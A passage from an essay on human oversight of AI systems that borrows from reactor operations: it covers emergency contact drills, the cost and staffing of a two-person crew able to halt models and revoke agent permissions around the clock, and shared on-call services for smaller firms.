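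Reactor operators practise the physical actions, but preparing for an AI emergency would also require practising how to contact people and make decisions in the same drill. An alert could reach a developer's on-call engineer at 3 a.m., with her usual manager treated as absent. She would have to halt a test job, find the official who needs to know and explain what she had seen. The official would have to decide whether to request further action, relying only on the people who answered. The organisers could then repeat the drill without any foreign nationals, or without anyone from one office.

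### What a crew rule for AI would cost

A large AI developer could adopt a minimum crew without waiting for a law. Suppose it wants two people on duty at all hours who can halt any model and withdraw any agent's permissions. Five pairs working in rotation would require ten qualified people. Even at $1 million a year each, including salary and training, they would cost $10 million a year, which is small compared with what such companies spend on computing. Finding ten people with the right knowledge would be harder than paying them, and most of them would otherwise be doing research.

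The rule would also have to cover cases where only one of them turns up. A reactor's licence allows the crew to fall below the minimum temporarily, under conditions fixed in advance, and a reactor in cold shutdown needs a smaller crew. A developer could likewise pause its riskiest agents when the crew is one short and continue work that one person can supervise.

Small companies could not afford ten people to oversee a few agents. They might share an on-call service, much as water companies lend each other staff, but one service for hundreds of customers would become a single point of failure if all their agents failed at the same time.
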